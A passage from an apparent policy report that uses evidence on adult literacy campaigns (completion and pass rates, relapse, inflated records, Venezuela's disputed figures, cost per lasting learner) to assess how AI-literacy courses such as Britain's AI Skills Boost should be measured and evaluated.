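Abadzi describes her median pass rate of 56% as a share of those who first enrolled, but warns that some programmes may have counted only the people who took the test. If the 56% is a share of enrolees, it is more than twice the 25% in the older rule. If it is a share of finishers, about 44% of enrolees passed (0.78 × 0.56). If it is a share of those tested, the proportion of enrolees who passed is lower still, by an unknown amount. Abadzi's remark that pass rates have hardly changed since 1976 fits best if the 56% is a share of finishers.

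If we also assume that half of those who pass relapse, as in the older rule, the efficiency rate is 28% if the median pass rate is a share of enrolees and 22% if it is a share of finishers. Both are about double the 12.5%, but they are rough estimates. The programmes that reported completion were not all the same ones that reported passes, so the product of the two medians does not describe any actual programme.

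Results from single programmes are more informative. The table gives six from Abadzi's review. Where it is unclear whether the pass rate is a share of finishers or of enrolees, the last column allows for both.

| Programme | Finished | Passed | Enrolees who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 1972 | 81% | 64% | 52% or 64% |
| Turkey, 1971–72 | 68% | 56% | 38% or 56% |
| Nepal | 50% | 40% | 20% or 40% |
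| Bangladesh, 1997 | 90% (government estimate) | 32% of finishers, on a retest | 29% |
| Indonesia, 1977–97 | 79–91% | 17–27% | 13–27% |
| Gambia, women's project | 25% | 30% of those who stayed | 7.5% |

The old rule predicts that 25% of enrolees will pass. Iran and Turkey did clearly better, although both programmes date from the period the rule describes. The Gambian project did far worse. It reached 7,000 women, but these rates imply that only about 525 learned to read and write simple sentences. The other three programmes come fairly close to 25% on at least one reading of their figures. So the rule is a reasonable starting point for the stages up to the test, though perhaps a little pessimistic. Results vary very widely around it, partly because the tests differed in difficulty.

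Indonesia's figures also show that a high completion rate can mislead. Most people who started a level of the course finished it. But the full literacy course lasted three years, and participants left after 1.6 years on average, often because the next level was not available where they lived. Organisers who report completion level by level count these people as finishers once for each level they finished, and never as drop-outs. Organisers who split an AI course into short modules and report completion for each one will get similarly high rates.

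### Missing and invented records

A World Bank project in Ghana in the 1990s enrolled 1.3 million people, of whom 726,714 (56%) had completed the nine-month course by the time the project ended. Yet the project's reported dropout rate was about 22%, which implies that 78% finished, and Abadzi's table of results gives a completion rate of 89.9%. Some learners may still have been in class when the project closed, which would explain part of the gap, and poor records may explain more. Teachers found the forms hard to fill in, many supervisors did not regularly visit their 15 classes, and some staff falsified records. Officials had complete statistics on participants even where nobody had kept basic class records.

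Teachers usually do the counting in literacy programmes, and many have little education themselves. A teacher may also leave a name on the register long after the person has stopped coming. Only five of the programmes Abadzi reviewed reported attendance, and the median was 62%. Many of the absent learners may in effect have dropped out while still counting towards the completion rate. Learners often repeat a course, but none of the programmes reported how many did. Evaluators of Tanzania's national programme, one of the most admired, found its reported statistics so unreliable that they refused to use them.

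In Bangladesh, the organisers reported that 92% of those who took the final test passed. Many new readers had preferred not to take it. Researchers then gave the same test again to people who had completed the course at 307 of the project's 6,075 centres, and 32.3% passed. Combining the government's estimate of 10% dropout with the 92% pass rate would suggest that 83% of enrolees had learned to read. Using the retest pass rate instead gives 29%. Some learners may have forgotten material between the tests, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference. The World Bank's report at the end of the project left out the retest and rated the outcome satisfactory.

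Most of the errors make a programme look better than it was, but they don't mean that organisers usually lie. Checking results in remote villages is slow and expensive. Researchers in Bangladesh described crossing rivers to reach graduates who turned out to be away that day.

### Who joins, who stays and who takes the test

Even accurate records would not show what a course would do for people who did not choose to take it. People who sign up for a literacy class may be more motivated, slightly richer or younger than their neighbours, or may have been to school before. In a Senegalese literacy project, an unknown number of the women had attended primary school. Once a course begins, people who are struggling are probably more likely to leave, and those who expect to fail can skip the test. A high pass rate may therefore come from a small and unusually able group. Abadzi found no study that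 tried to prevent this self-selection or estimate its size.

Self-selection can also make comparisons unfair to mass campaigns. Cuba's organisers tried to reach every illiterate adult and used social pressure to bring in reluctant learners. A programme that waits for volunteers will get people who are easier to teach, so its pass rate may be higher even if its lessons are worse.

Researchers can deal with much of the problem by choosing at random which villages get classes. If they test drop-outs as well as finishers, and compare them with similar people in villages without classes, the difference shows what the offer of a course achieved. *Making Sense of the Shapes* (Aker, Berry and Sawyer, 2023) reviewed several recent adult education studies that used random assignment, along with other research, and found that dropout was high almost everywhere, from 17% in Niger to 58% in India. Attendance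 was irregular even among people who stayed to the end. In at least one of the Niger trials, learners who came to 80% of the classes received a bag of grain each month, which may have helped to keep them there.

Aker and colleagues explain the dropout mainly by the competing demands on adults' time. A typical African literacy course takes about 480 hours, and people with farms and families will give up that much time only if they see some benefit soon. The clearest advantage of short AI courses is that they should lose fewer people for lack of time, because almost anyone can find 90 minutes. But people also have less reason to care whether they finish a short course, and a high completion rate is less of an achievement when finishing takes so little effort.

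### Venezuela's 1.5 million new readers

Venezuela's official total differed widely from other evidence. President Hugo Chávez's government launched Misión Robinson in 2003, using the Cuban "Yo, sí puedo" method in courses of about seven weeks. On 28 October 2005 it declared the country free of illiteracy and said it had taught about 1.5 million people to read and write. UNESCO's director general and Spain's prime minister praised the achievement.

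Francisco Rodríguez, an economist and a critic of the government, set out the difficulties in an article for the Independent Institute, an American think tank. The 2001 census had found only 1.08 million illiterate people in Venezuela, and the number had never exceeded 1.5 million since records began in 1936. The government said it had hired 1.8% of the labour force as paid trainers, but Rodríguez found no evidence of them in the employment statistics or the budget. In the government's own household surveys, the number of illiterate people over 15 fell by about 8%, from 1,107,793 in early 2003 to 1,014,441 in late 2005, and he attributed most of that fall to changes in the age of the population.

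Ortega and Rodríguez (2008), in *Freed from Illiteracy*, used survey data from 1975 to 2005 to estimate the programme's own effect. Literacy in each age group was already changing before the programme began, so they tested whether it rose faster than those trends predicted. They found at most a small improvement, and in many versions of the calculation they could not distinguish it from zero. Two other methods, following people born in the same years and comparing changes between states, gave much the same result. In an earlier version, Ortega, Rodríguez and Miguel (2006) discussed the result alongside other research on adult literacy programmes, which they said "have usually been expensive failures".

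The main reply came from the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a think tank in Washington, and not from the Venezuelan government. Weisbrot (2008), in *An Empty Research Agenda*, objected that the household survey was not designed to measure literacy. The interviewer asks whoever is at home whether each member of the family can read or write. A woman might say yes about a brother who can only sign his name. If he then took the course and learned to read properly, she would still say yes, and the survey would record no change. Weisbrot wanted participants tested before and after the course. He also reported that other reasonable versions of the calculation showed a statistically significant effect. In a fuller reply, Rosnick and Weisbrot (2008) argued that the survey was too crude to show how large the programme had been.

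Rodríguez answered in *How Not to Defend the Revolution* (2008) that Weisbrot had misread his own estimates, which supported the opposite conclusion. *Godzilla vs. Bambi* (Quico, 2008), a post on a Venezuelan blog, quotes a passage in which Rodríguez put the programme at no more than a thirtieth of its claimed size, which would be about 50,000 people.

Weisbrot's criticism of the survey is sound, and it could even explain how a country with 1.08 million illiterate people might teach 1.5 million, if many of the learners could already read a little. But it does not show that illiteracy had ended, as the government declared. In late 2005, families still described about a million of their own members as unable to read or write. Some of these answers may have been out of date, but probably not most. A statistically significant effect would not do much to support the declaration either, since the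 effect could still be far smaller than the government claimed. Weisbrot himself accepted that the government may have exaggerated. We still don't know how much the people who attended learned, because the researchers had no test from before and after the course.

The programme's president later gave a higher official total of 1,815,839, according to the Venezuelan news site Diario El Vistazo. If the Cuban institute's international total of 7 million "Yo, sí puedo" graduates includes Venezuela's 1.5 million, more than a fifth of it depends on that disputed figure.

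### How literacy rises when no adult learns to read

A national literacy rate can rise even if every adult literacy class fails. For example, a country might have five adult age groups of equal size, with literacy rates of 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% from youngest to oldest, which makes the national rate 50%. Ten years later, the oldest group has died, everyone else has moved up one age group, and a new group has left school with 95% able to read. The national rate is now 67%, although nobody has learned to read as an adult.

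In *Improving Adult Literacy Without Improving The Literacy of Adults*, Barakat measured how much this matters. The data came from surveys in 30 developing countries since 2000, in which interviewers used a simple card to test whether women could read. Barakat compared women born in the same years across surveys. If 35-year-olds in 2010 read better or worse than 25-year-olds did in 2000, that generation's literacy rate has changed since it left school. If the two groups do equally well, a rise in the national rate must have another cause. Deaths and migration could also change the result, so Barakat estimated how large their effect might be.

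In most of the countries, the rise in the national rate greatly overstated how many women had learned to read as adults. A few countries showed changes within a generation that deaths and migration could not easily explain, and these may be real gains or losses of skill. The study covers only women aged 20 to 49, and leaving out older people makes the effect of one generation replacing another look larger. But the finding agrees with research from the 1990s that used census data for whole regions. One UNESCO monitoring report promoted adult education while relying on projections that assumed nobody became literate after age 19.

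Barakat's finding adds to the doubts about the long Soviet and Tanzanian campaigns. It shows that a national rate is the wrong measure of adult classes, but it does not prove that the classes fail.

Public understanding of AI could rise in a similar way, and probably faster. Young people will learn about AI at school, and adults will pick up some knowledge from their jobs, the news and chatbots. If a survey in 2030 finds that people understand AI better than in 2026, the government will be tempted to credit its course. To find out whether the course helped, an assessor would have to compare people who were offered it with similar people who were not.

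### What Britain has counted

Britain has already had trouble counting online learners. In 2020, the Department for Education spent more than £1 million on the Skills Toolkit, a website that directed people to free courses in digital skills and numeracy. The education newspaper FE Week found that the published figures counted web hits as "registrations", and that some "completions" were people who had looked at a resource for three minutes. The statistics regulator raised concerns, and the department temporarily stopped publishing the data. Patel (2026) reports in *AI Skills Hub risks ‘copy and paste of past failure’* that the figures had misled Parliament and that the site closed after two years.

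With definitions like those, a person who opened a page, read for three minutes and left could count as having enrolled in a course and finished it, so the completion rate would be high but would not measure learning.

The numbers for AI Skills Boost, the current programme, are much larger. The UK government counts 1,001,147 courses completed between June 2025 and January 2026. The total includes partner companies' courses for customers and their own staff, as well as courses under One Big Thing, the government's training scheme for civil servants. The government will not publish figures for each company or course because it considers them commercially sensitive, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the courses were short introductions and how many were advanced training for engineers.

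In May 2026, a member of Parliament asked how the science department tracked the number of people taking courses through its website, the AI Skills Hub, and what the latest figures were. In its written answer of 5 June, in the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the department reported 65,965 registered learners as of 24 April. It repeated the total of over a million courses and promised an update shortly, but did not explain how it tracks the numbers.

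These two figures almost certainly do not describe the same people. If they did, each person would have completed about 15 courses on average. The million is the number of courses finished, many of them on the companies' own websites, where nobody needs an account on the government's hub. The 65,965 is the number of people with accounts. Some of them may never have started a course, since visitors must register to see the catalogue and may only have wanted to look around. The count of courses also stops in January, when the government was expanding the hub, while the count of accounts is from three months later.

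The number of accounts therefore can't replace the missing number of people who started. The number of people represented by the million courses is also unknown. It would be a million if the average learner took one course, but about 200,000 if the average was five. The government's target is 10 million workers, so counting each course as a worker could greatly overstate its progress.

There is a case for counting broadly, because the programme is meant to raise skills across the workforce, and that includes employees of Barclays and BT. People may also be more likely to take a course that their employer provides than to find one on a government website. Phil Smith of Skills England told FE Week that his agency had worked with the technology companies to make sure the selected courses met employers' needs. But the companies might have trained many of these employees anyway, in which case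 that training is not a result of the programme.

Self-selection is likely to be strong here as well. Staff at technology companies and banks probably know more about AI than most people before they start. Sue Pember, of the adult education network HOLEX, doubted that the hub would support people with low skills or little confidence online, and found it hard to navigate. About 60% of the hub's more than 590 courses charge a fee, although nearly all the courses from Microsoft, Google and Amazon are free. Pember said the lesson of the Skills Toolkit was to look at take-up and outcomes instead of headline registrations.

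The same distinctions apply to Elements of AI, the free Finnish online course. Its first target was 1% of Finns, or about 55,000 people. That could mean that many people signing up, finishing, or being able to explain later what AI can and cannot do, and each would be a greater achievement than the one before. Signing up takes a minute, while finishing takes tens of hours. Open online courses usually lose most of the people who register, so the number of sign-ups gives only an upper limit on the number who finished.

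Online courses have a large advantage over village literacy classes because the provider's computers can record who starts, how far they get and how they answer each question. No teacher has to keep a register, and no researcher has to travel to check it. Britain's partner companies could remove the names and publish how many different people started each introductory course, finished it and passed a test, with their own employees listed separately. Canada could do the same for its public course from the first day if the community organisations offering it use the same definitions as the website.

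## Estimating how much is learned and how much is kept

A typical African literacy course runs three hours a day, five days a week, for 32 weeks, or about 480 hours. South Africa's national programme, Kha Ri Gude, offered 240 hours over six months, and feedback from the programme suggests this may have been too little. One programme in Ghana ran for 21 months, with two or three classes a week of two or three hours each, or between 360 and 820 hours in total. Aker and colleagues, who collected these figures, note that the Ghanaian course also taught ways to earn a living, so reading took up only part of the time.

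VoxDev's *What do we know about literacy learning in adulthood?* (2024), an article for policymakers, gives an estimate of 400 hours for an adult to reach basic literacy. The programmes it mentions range from 250 hours in Pakistan to 450 in Afghanistan. Learners miss classes, so they receive fewer hours than are scheduled. At the median attendance of 62% that Abadzi found, a learner on a 480-hour course would attend about 300 hours.

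The short AI courses in Britain and Canada last from less than 20 minutes to three hours. An adult who reads well can learn many facts about AI in three hours, but judging a minister's claim about a safety test is partly a skill, which takes practice. Aker and colleagues cite research in which adolescents who struggled with reading needed up to 90 hours to master one new reading skill.

### What learners could do when the course ended

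In one trial in Niger, researchers randomly chose which villages would get an adult education programme. Learners in those villages became better at recognising letters and words than people in villages without classes. But fewer than 15% reached the reading speed specialists consider the minimum for understanding a text, and fewer than 12% could complete any of the comprehension tests. In some of the villages with classes, the organisers also phoned teachers and students to ask how the lessons were going. The calls nearly doubled the gains, an effect Aker and colleagues attribute mainly to better motivation.

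Another trial in Niger compared the standard course with a version that also taught people to use a simple mobile phone. The phone lessons raised writing and maths scores by about 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move an average learner from the middle of the group to ahead of about 58% of it. Every village in the trial had classes, so the result measures the effect of adding phone lessons, not the effect of the classes themselves.

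Gains in other randomised trials ranged from 0.07 to 0.37 standard deviations, according to VoxDev. When nearly everyone starts close to zero, scores are bunched together, so a small improvement counts as a large effect in these units. Aker and colleagues describe the effects of a computer-based course in India as large, yet VoxDev reports that it raised reading speed by only 1.7 to 4.8 words a minute, when a literate person needs about 45.

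Understanding is harder to teach than recognising words. An American trial taught adults strategies for noticing when they had not understood something. It found no significant benefit, and the researchers attributed this to too few hours of teaching. People need much the same ability to notice when a chatbot's fluent answer has not answered their question.

Phone-based lessons did much better in Los Angeles. Cell-Ed teaches a standard Spanish literacy curriculum on a basic mobile phone through calls, text messages and quizzes, split into more than 400 very short modules. After four months, Spanish speakers with low literacy had gained as much as children gain in two years of school. These learners had some advantages over villagers in Niger, since Spanish spelling is regular and a large city is full of things to read. Still, Cell-Ed is the literacy programme most like an online AI course,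 because people study alone in their spare time. Its results suggest that short modules can teach a lot if learners take hundreds of them over several months.

### How a slow reader loses the skill

Abadzi attributes relapse to the limits of short-term memory, which holds about seven items for about 12 seconds. Beginners work out a word letter by letter, while skilled readers recognise most words at once. A beginner who takes too long over a sentence forgets the start before reaching the end. Abadzi therefore proposes that learners should be able to read a word every 1 to 1.5 seconds by the end of a course, with about 95% of words correct.

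At 1.5 seconds a word, a person can read eight words in 12 seconds. New readers in Burkina Faso took 2.2 seconds a word, so they could read only five in that time. They also read only 80–87% of words correctly. If mistakes fall at random, someone who gets 95% of words right will read a ten-word sentence without a mistake about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), compared with about 20% for someone who gets 85% right.

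People who read this slowly must go over a sentence several times to understand it. Reading tires them and they learn little from it, so they avoid it. Without practice, they begin to forget the sounds of the letters, which makes them read even more slowly. People above the threshold get practice with almost no effort from the signs and labels they pass. Adults find the threshold harder to reach than children do. Those who learned to read as adults read more slowly than people who learned in childhood, even when equally accurate.

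Aker and colleagues define the threshold inconsistently, in one place as a word every 1 to 1.5 seconds (40 to 60 words a minute) and in another as 1.5 words a second (90 a minute). VoxDev's benchmark of 45 words a minute fits the slower definition. The Niger result uses the faster one, so if the slower one is right, more than 15% of those learners may have read well enough to keep practising. The studies of relapse fit Abadzi's explanation, but she reports their pass rates without reading speeds, so they cannot show that the slowest readers were the ones who lost the skill.

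### Who kept the skill and who lost it

Few programmes retest their graduates. The table lists the later results Abadzi found and the main reason to be careful about each.

| Programme | Later result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Total Literacy Campaign in Ajmer, India | 15% were still literate | Abadzi gives neither the interval nor the number tested |
| National project in Bangladesh | About a third passed in reading and writing, and 27% in arithmetic, after two and a half years | Many may never have learned |
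| National project in Ghana | 40% had lapsed by 1994 | The project did not test achievement in its early years |
| Nijera Shikhi, Bangladesh | 73% kept their skills at two sites and 41% at a third, after three years | Researchers could retest only 19 people |
| Rural courses in Burkina Faso | Many who passed in 2001 had forgotten most letters a year later | Informal assessment with no count |
| Uganda | Almost no loss after two years | 73% had been to school |
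| Indonesia | Almost no relapse | 62% had been to school, and few learners passed at the end |

Most of the people who failed tests after taking part in Bangladesh's national project had probably never learned to read properly, though the project is often cited as an example of relapse. About a third of those who had completed the course passed when researchers retested them, and about a third of another sample passed in reading two and a half years after the course. If the two groups were similar, hardly anyone forgot how to read between the two tests.

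Ghana's figure has a similar problem because there are no early test scores to show what the 40% could do before they lapsed. Abadzi's summary of the project also says that 80% of graduates read and wrote adequately. Both figures can be right only if they describe different groups or are based on different standards.

The old rule that half of the people who pass will later relapse is a rough estimate from the 1970s, and these studies do little to improve it. Researchers have to test the same people twice to distinguish forgetting from a failure to learn. The Nijera Shikhi study did that, but only with 19 people who happened to be at home and willing to take a test, which is too few to give a reliable rate.

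Uganda and Indonesia show that relapse is not inevitable. Some of the Ugandan graduates even improved after the course. Their earlier schooling may have brought them closer to the speed at which reading becomes easy, or the course may have revived a skill they once had. In Indonesia, the learners who had been to school had attended for an average of 2.4 years. But few of the programme's learners passed the final test, so most had little skill to lose.

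People who take AI courses are more like the Ugandan graduates than like the villagers in Niger, because they can keep reading about the subject without much effort. This removes one cause of relapse, but it does not help them remember facts they never use, and few of them will have an earlier education in AI to revive.

### What practice adds

The Cuban and Tanzanian campaigns gave new readers more to read so that they would not lose the skill. The World Bank's early literacy projects provided almost no reading material or library services. Later ones tried to do better, such as a follow-up project in Bangladesh that planned 6,900 village centres where 1.6 million new readers could continue learning.

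Follow-up reading material only helps if people read it, and in Ghana demand for newspapers was much lower than the organisers had expected. Abadzi also doubts that many adults can spare the time for further classes. Follow-up reading plausibly helps, but none of the studies she reviews isolates its effect.

The evidence for daily use is stronger. In the Niger trial that taught people to use mobile phones, the extra gain was still there six months and two years after the programme. Aker and colleagues credit the phones, which gave people a reason to write and calculate outside class. In the Indian trial of computer lessons, learners' advantage over people without lessons was larger about a year after the course than at the end of it. Learners may still have forgotten some of what they were taught, since in Niger both groups could have lost skill at the same rate. But something that learners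 already wanted to use seems to have helped them more than a supply of newspapers.

People who have taken an AI course will get practice using chatbots, but this may not teach them to judge what a chatbot tells them. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), participants spent four weeks deciding whether items of information were true or false, sometimes with a persuasive chatbot's help. They did much better with it. But their accuracy on new items they judged alone afterwards, in the same session, fell by about 8 percentage points at each step of the study, and their accuracy before using the chatbot fell by 3.5 points a step. Tiredness may explain some of the decline, but there was no sign that four weeks of help had taught people to do the task themselves.

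An AI course could instead ask people to work out their own answer first and then check it. That would be closer to how learners used phones in Niger, where they had to write the messages themselves.

### Financial education and the dispute over fading

Courses about money resemble AI courses. Most people who take them can read, the courses are short, and they teach general ideas that people may not need until much later. Governments have also promoted both kinds of course in response to products that ordinary people find hard to understand.

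*Financial Literacy, Financial Education and Downstream Financial Behaviors* (Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer, 2013) combined the results of 201 studies, 90 of which measured the effect of teaching. The teaching explained about 0.1% of the differences in how people managed their money. That is roughly as if 52 in 100 people saved for retirement after taking a course, compared with 48 in 100 without it. In the 15 studies that used random assignment, the effect was even smaller and could have been zero.

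They also found that longer courses had larger effects at first, but these faded faster. One hour of teaching had as much effect immediately afterwards as 12 hours had ten months later. After 18.5 months, even 24 hours of teaching had no statistically significant effect.

The evidence for this fading is weaker than the precise numbers make it seem. Only 29 papers reported how long after the course they measured behaviour. The analysis compares different courses at different delays, so the courses measured later may have been worse for other reasons. It also covers what people did, not what they knew, and someone with nothing to save may still remember how compound interest works.

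The courses may also have taught little in the first place. In 12 papers that measured both knowledge and behaviour, teaching explained 0.44% of the differences in knowledge. Science and maths teaching explained about five times as much in earlier research.

*Financial education affects financial knowledge and downstream behaviors* (Kaiser, Lusardi and colleagues, 2022), a later analysis, reached a much more favourable conclusion. It covered only randomised experiments, pooling 76 of them with more than 160,000 participants in total. On average, the courses improved both knowledge and behaviour, by about as much as teaching does in other subjects. The result held after adjusting for journals' tendency to publish successes. This analysis is better evidence than the earlier one on whether financial education works at all, because it includes several times as many randomised trials.

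It is weaker evidence on whether the effects fade. According to slides about the research from GFLEC (2020), an American centre for financial literacy, the experiments measured effects after 30 weeks on average. In later slides, GFLEC (2021) reports "no evidence to support or refute decay" six months or more after a course. Fernandes and colleagues estimated that a 12-hour course would still have some effect after ten months. So the two analyses disagree about the size of the effect, but both could be right about fading. A course might still help after seven months and have stopped helping by the end of the second year.

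Fernandes and colleagues recommend "just in time" teaching, given shortly before the decision it is meant to help with. A bank can explain mortgages to people who are about to take one out. Teaching for democratic oversight is harder to time, because a citizen may take a course this year and have no occasion to use it until an election three years later. But some occasions are scheduled in advance. A council could offer a short course before it consults residents about a fraud detection system, and a parliament could do the same before it opens an inquiry to public comments.

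### Short lessons about AI

A brief lesson can change how people respond to AI, at least for a few minutes. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans. Participants gave their opinion on a political question and then talked with a chatbot instructed to change it. Before the conversation, some read a short warning that chatbots can make mistakes, can be instructed to persuade, and may present only one side. The warning reduced the change in opinion by 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 59%.

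The warning reduced the shift in opinions by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Without a warning, opinions moved by an average of 8.4 points, so the reduction was closer to a quarter than a half. The percentage is higher because Orchinik and Rand calculated the reduction for each topic and style of persuasion before averaging, and opinions moved much further on some topics than on others. Either way, it is a good result for a few sentences of text. People's general trust in AI did not fall significantly, which suggests that the warning did not just make them hostile to AI. It might still have made them resist sound arguments as well as weak ones.

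Participants answered the final questions right after the conversation, when the warning was still fresh in their minds. The study therefore shows what a notice beside a chat window might achieve, but it provides little evidence about what people would remember from a course they took months earlier.

Longer tutorials have not always done better. In *Thinking Like a Scientist*, Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) tested interactive simulations on topics such as bias in data and fairness. The 605 American adults in the study used a simulation, read the same material as a plain document, or had no tutorial. Those who used the simulations improved on three of the four topics. On judging whether a dataset represents people fairly, for example, their average score rose from 53% to 67%.

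But people with no tutorial improved on that topic too, from 46% to 58%, probably because answering the first set of questions had made them think about the subject. Once the researchers allowed for differences in starting scores, they found no significant difference between the three groups. However, people who had used the simulations did better on topics they had not studied than people who had no tutorial.

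Results were worst for large language models, the topic closest to today's public debate. Scores on this topic fell somewhat in all three groups, yet people who had used the simulation rated their own AI literacy higher afterwards. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are less intuitive than questions of fairness and need more guided examples. They did not test whether anyone remembered the material later.

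How much people appear to learn also depends on how closely the test matches the lesson. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* followed small groups of trainees, including members of the US Navy, through a course for AI users. Their scores rose clearly on the end-of-unit quizzes but not on two broader tests of AI literacy. With so few trainees, the broader tests could have missed a modest gain. Even so, a government that reports only the results of its own end-of-course quiz will probably overstate what people can do with the material.

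Most of these studies ended on the day of the lesson, as did the experiment with the LLMimic tutorial. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, also tested people two weeks later. They assigned 1,200 Americans to one of five short lessons on spotting AI-generated images, or to no lesson, and then showed them a mixture of real and fake pictures.

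| Lesson | Fakes spotted straight afterwards | Fakes spotted two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 61% | 64% |
| Written tips | 69% | 68% |
| Written tips with example pictures | 74% | 68% |
| Game of finding the errors | 66% | 62% |
| Practice with right or wrong feedback | 60% | 64% |
| Explanation of how image generators work | 64% | 64% |

The tips with pictures gave people an advantage of 13 percentage points on the day. Two weeks later it had shrunk to about 5 points, and by then none of the lessons had a statistically significant effect. Some of the benefit may have remained undetected, because about 30% of participants did not return and a 5-point difference is harder to tell from chance in a smaller group. The advantage from the written tips alone seems to have lasted better, falling from 7 points to between 4 and 5, but that could also be chance.

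In this experiment, explaining how image generators work made no significant difference to people's practical judgement, even on the day they were taught, whereas a list of things to look for helped. Many AI courses begin with this kind of explanation, which may still help people follow a policy debate.

In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a short conversation with an AI system designed for the purpose made participants more willing to accept that they might be wrong. Among 400 people, the effect was the same size after 14 days as at the start. The study measured an attitude, not knowledge about AI, and the two may not last equally well. Still, it might be easier for an AI course to leave people with a habit of doubt than with knowledge of specific facts.

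Testing people months later is quite practical online. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) tracked learners who had discussed common misconceptions with a chatbot or read a textbook passage. After two months, between 8% and 20% of each group had dropped out. *Evaluating the Effects of a Low-Cost, Online Financial Education Program* (Clark, Lin and colleagues, 2024) surveyed older people twice, eight months apart. A government with the email addresses of a million learners could invite a few thousand at random to take a test after six months.

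### Remembering things that are no longer true

A person who took an AI course in 2024 may remember it perfectly and still be wrong, because AI has changed since. Literacy courses do not have this problem, because the alphabet stays the same. Forgetting and obsolescence need different remedies, because practice reduces forgetting but also reinforces outdated rules.

The table gives four points that introductory courses commonly taught in 2024. Each one contained a more general lesson that has lasted better.

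| Common advice in 2024 | What had changed by late 2026 | What was still true |
|---|---|---|
| Look for extra fingers and garbled lettering to spot AI-generated pictures. | Newer image generators seldom make these mistakes, so a picture without them may still be fake. | Find out where a picture came from before relying on it. |
| A chatbot knows nothing that happened after its training ended. | Many chatbots search the web before answering. | An answer may be out of date, so check the source and its date. |
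| Chatbots are poor at mathematics and long chains of reasoning. | The best models are very good at both. | A confident and fluent answer can be false. |
| A chatbot only writes text, and a person has to act on it. | AI agents run programs, use websites and carry out long tasks. | Some person or organisation decides what the system may do and should answer for the result. |

Advice on spotting fake pictures shows how quickly this can happen. Geissler and colleagues taught people to look for missing or merged fingers, glossy skin and unreadable text, using some examples made with a 2023 image generator. They note that detection software soon goes out of date as generators improve. Tips for human viewers can go out of date for the same reason. A fake with well-drawn hands will reassure someone who still relies on counting fingers, which may leave them worse off than someone who has forgotten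 the lesson.

Other lessons stay accurate for longer. Chatbots still make mistakes and follow instructions that the user cannot see, so the warning that Orchinik and Rand used would have been accurate in 2024 and remains so. The same is true of the points about bias in the simulations that Zhao and colleagues tested. A system that learns from past hiring decisions can repeat the prejudice in them, however capable it becomes.

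An invented example shows how forgetting and obsolescence combine. Suppose that after two years a learner remembers half of what a course taught, and that 70% of the course is still true. If people forget true and outdated points equally often, 35% of the course is both remembered and true (0.5 × 0.7), and 15% is remembered but no longer true. The learner would score 50% on a test that reused the original questions, because it would count the outdated 15% as correct.

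Assessors therefore need to revise their questions before they test people again, and to report outdated beliefs separately from things people have forgotten. Questions about who tested a system, or how many of the people it flags are innocent, should need less revision than questions about what the latest chatbot can do. A course built around the right-hand column of the table would also go out of date more slowly, though it might seem less useful to someone who wants help with a particular tool at work.

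Providers can correct an online course in an afternoon, but the correction does not reach people who finished it the year before. A short message every few months, with a new example and a question to answer, could update what they know and give them some practice. The phone calls in Niger suggest small prompts can help, although those calls went to people still attending classes.

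## Working out the cost of each lasting learner

A literacy programme that spends less on each person who enrols can still spend more for each lasting learner. Suppose one programme spends US$10 on each person who enrols, and 5% of its learners still meet the standard a year or two later. Another spends US$40, and 40% of its learners still meet the standard. The first has spent $200 for each lasting learner, and the second $100.

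An assessor can divide the same budget by four different groups of people:

- **Cost per participant** is the budget divided by everyone who enrolled.
- **Cost per completer** is the budget divided by those who stayed to the end.
- **Cost per successful learner** is the budget divided by those who passed the final test.
- **Cost per lasting learner** is the budget divided by the number of lasting learners. It equals the cost per participant divided by the efficiency rate.

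The table shows the four costs for a programme that spends $12,850 on 1,000 people and loses half of those remaining at each stage, as in the old rule of thumb.

| Group | People | Cost for each |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 1,000 | $12.85 |
| Finished | 500 | $25.70 |
| Passed | 250 | $51.40 |
| Still met the standard later | 125 | $102.80 |

The Gambian women's project had about $1.5 million for training, and about 525 of its 7,000 learners passed. If literacy classes had used the whole sum, they would have cost $214 per participant and nearly $2,900 per successful learner. The real costs must have been lower, because the money also paid for other kinds of training.

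### What World Bank literacy projects cost

Many of the published figures come from adult education specialist John Oxenham's 2002 comparison of World Bank projects. Abadzi used it to put the cost per participant at $5.46 to $57.67, with a median of $12.85, and the cost per completer at $11.73 to $73.65. She put the cost per successful learner at $36.43 to $174.60, about three times the cost per participant.

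The economist Niels-Hugo Blunch used figures from the same comparison in a review published by IZA World of Labor. His costs per participant and per completer match Abadzi's, but his cost for each person who completed a course and passed a test is only $11.73 to $76.70.

Abadzi's higher range, which covers four projects (two in Ghana, one in Bangladesh and one in Senegal), is based on assumed success rates rather than test results. She states in her cost table that she assumes 70% success, but dividing the costs per participant by 70% does not produce her figures. Three of the four fit a rate of 56%, which would result from assuming that 80% of enrolees finish and 70% of finishers pass. For Bangladesh, for example, $20.40 ÷ 0.56 = $36.43.

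The Senegal figure of $174.60 per successful learner also seems to rest on an outdated cost. With a 56% success rate, it is consistent with a cost of $97.78 per participant, which was the planners' estimate before the project began. The same table gives a later cost of $57.67 per participant, or about $103 per successful learner. This mismatch helps to explain why successful learners seemed to cost three times as much as participants, when a 56% success rate implies about 1.8 times as much.

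Blunch's range is probably too low. If the same projects are at the ends of both ranges, every finisher passed in the cheapest project and 96% passed in the most expensive. Few literacy programmes do that well when someone checks the results. A range of about $36 to $103 is more believable for the four projects in Abadzi's table, but it still depends on the assumed 56%.

For Bangladesh, a test result can replace the assumption. The retest described earlier implied that 29% of enrolees had learned to read, which raises the cost per successful learner from $36 to about $70. But the figure of $20.40 per participant is doubtful. It is the project's listed funding of $51 million divided by its target of 2.5 million people. Abadzi's list of projects also gives a total cost of $24.3 million and 2.9 million actual participants, which imply about $8.40 per participant and $29 per successful learner.

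Literacy organisations' own figures imply that very few learners fail. A survey in the Global Campaign for Education's *Writing the wrongs* found these average costs:

| Region | Per enrolled learner | Per successful learner | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | $47 | $68 | 69% |
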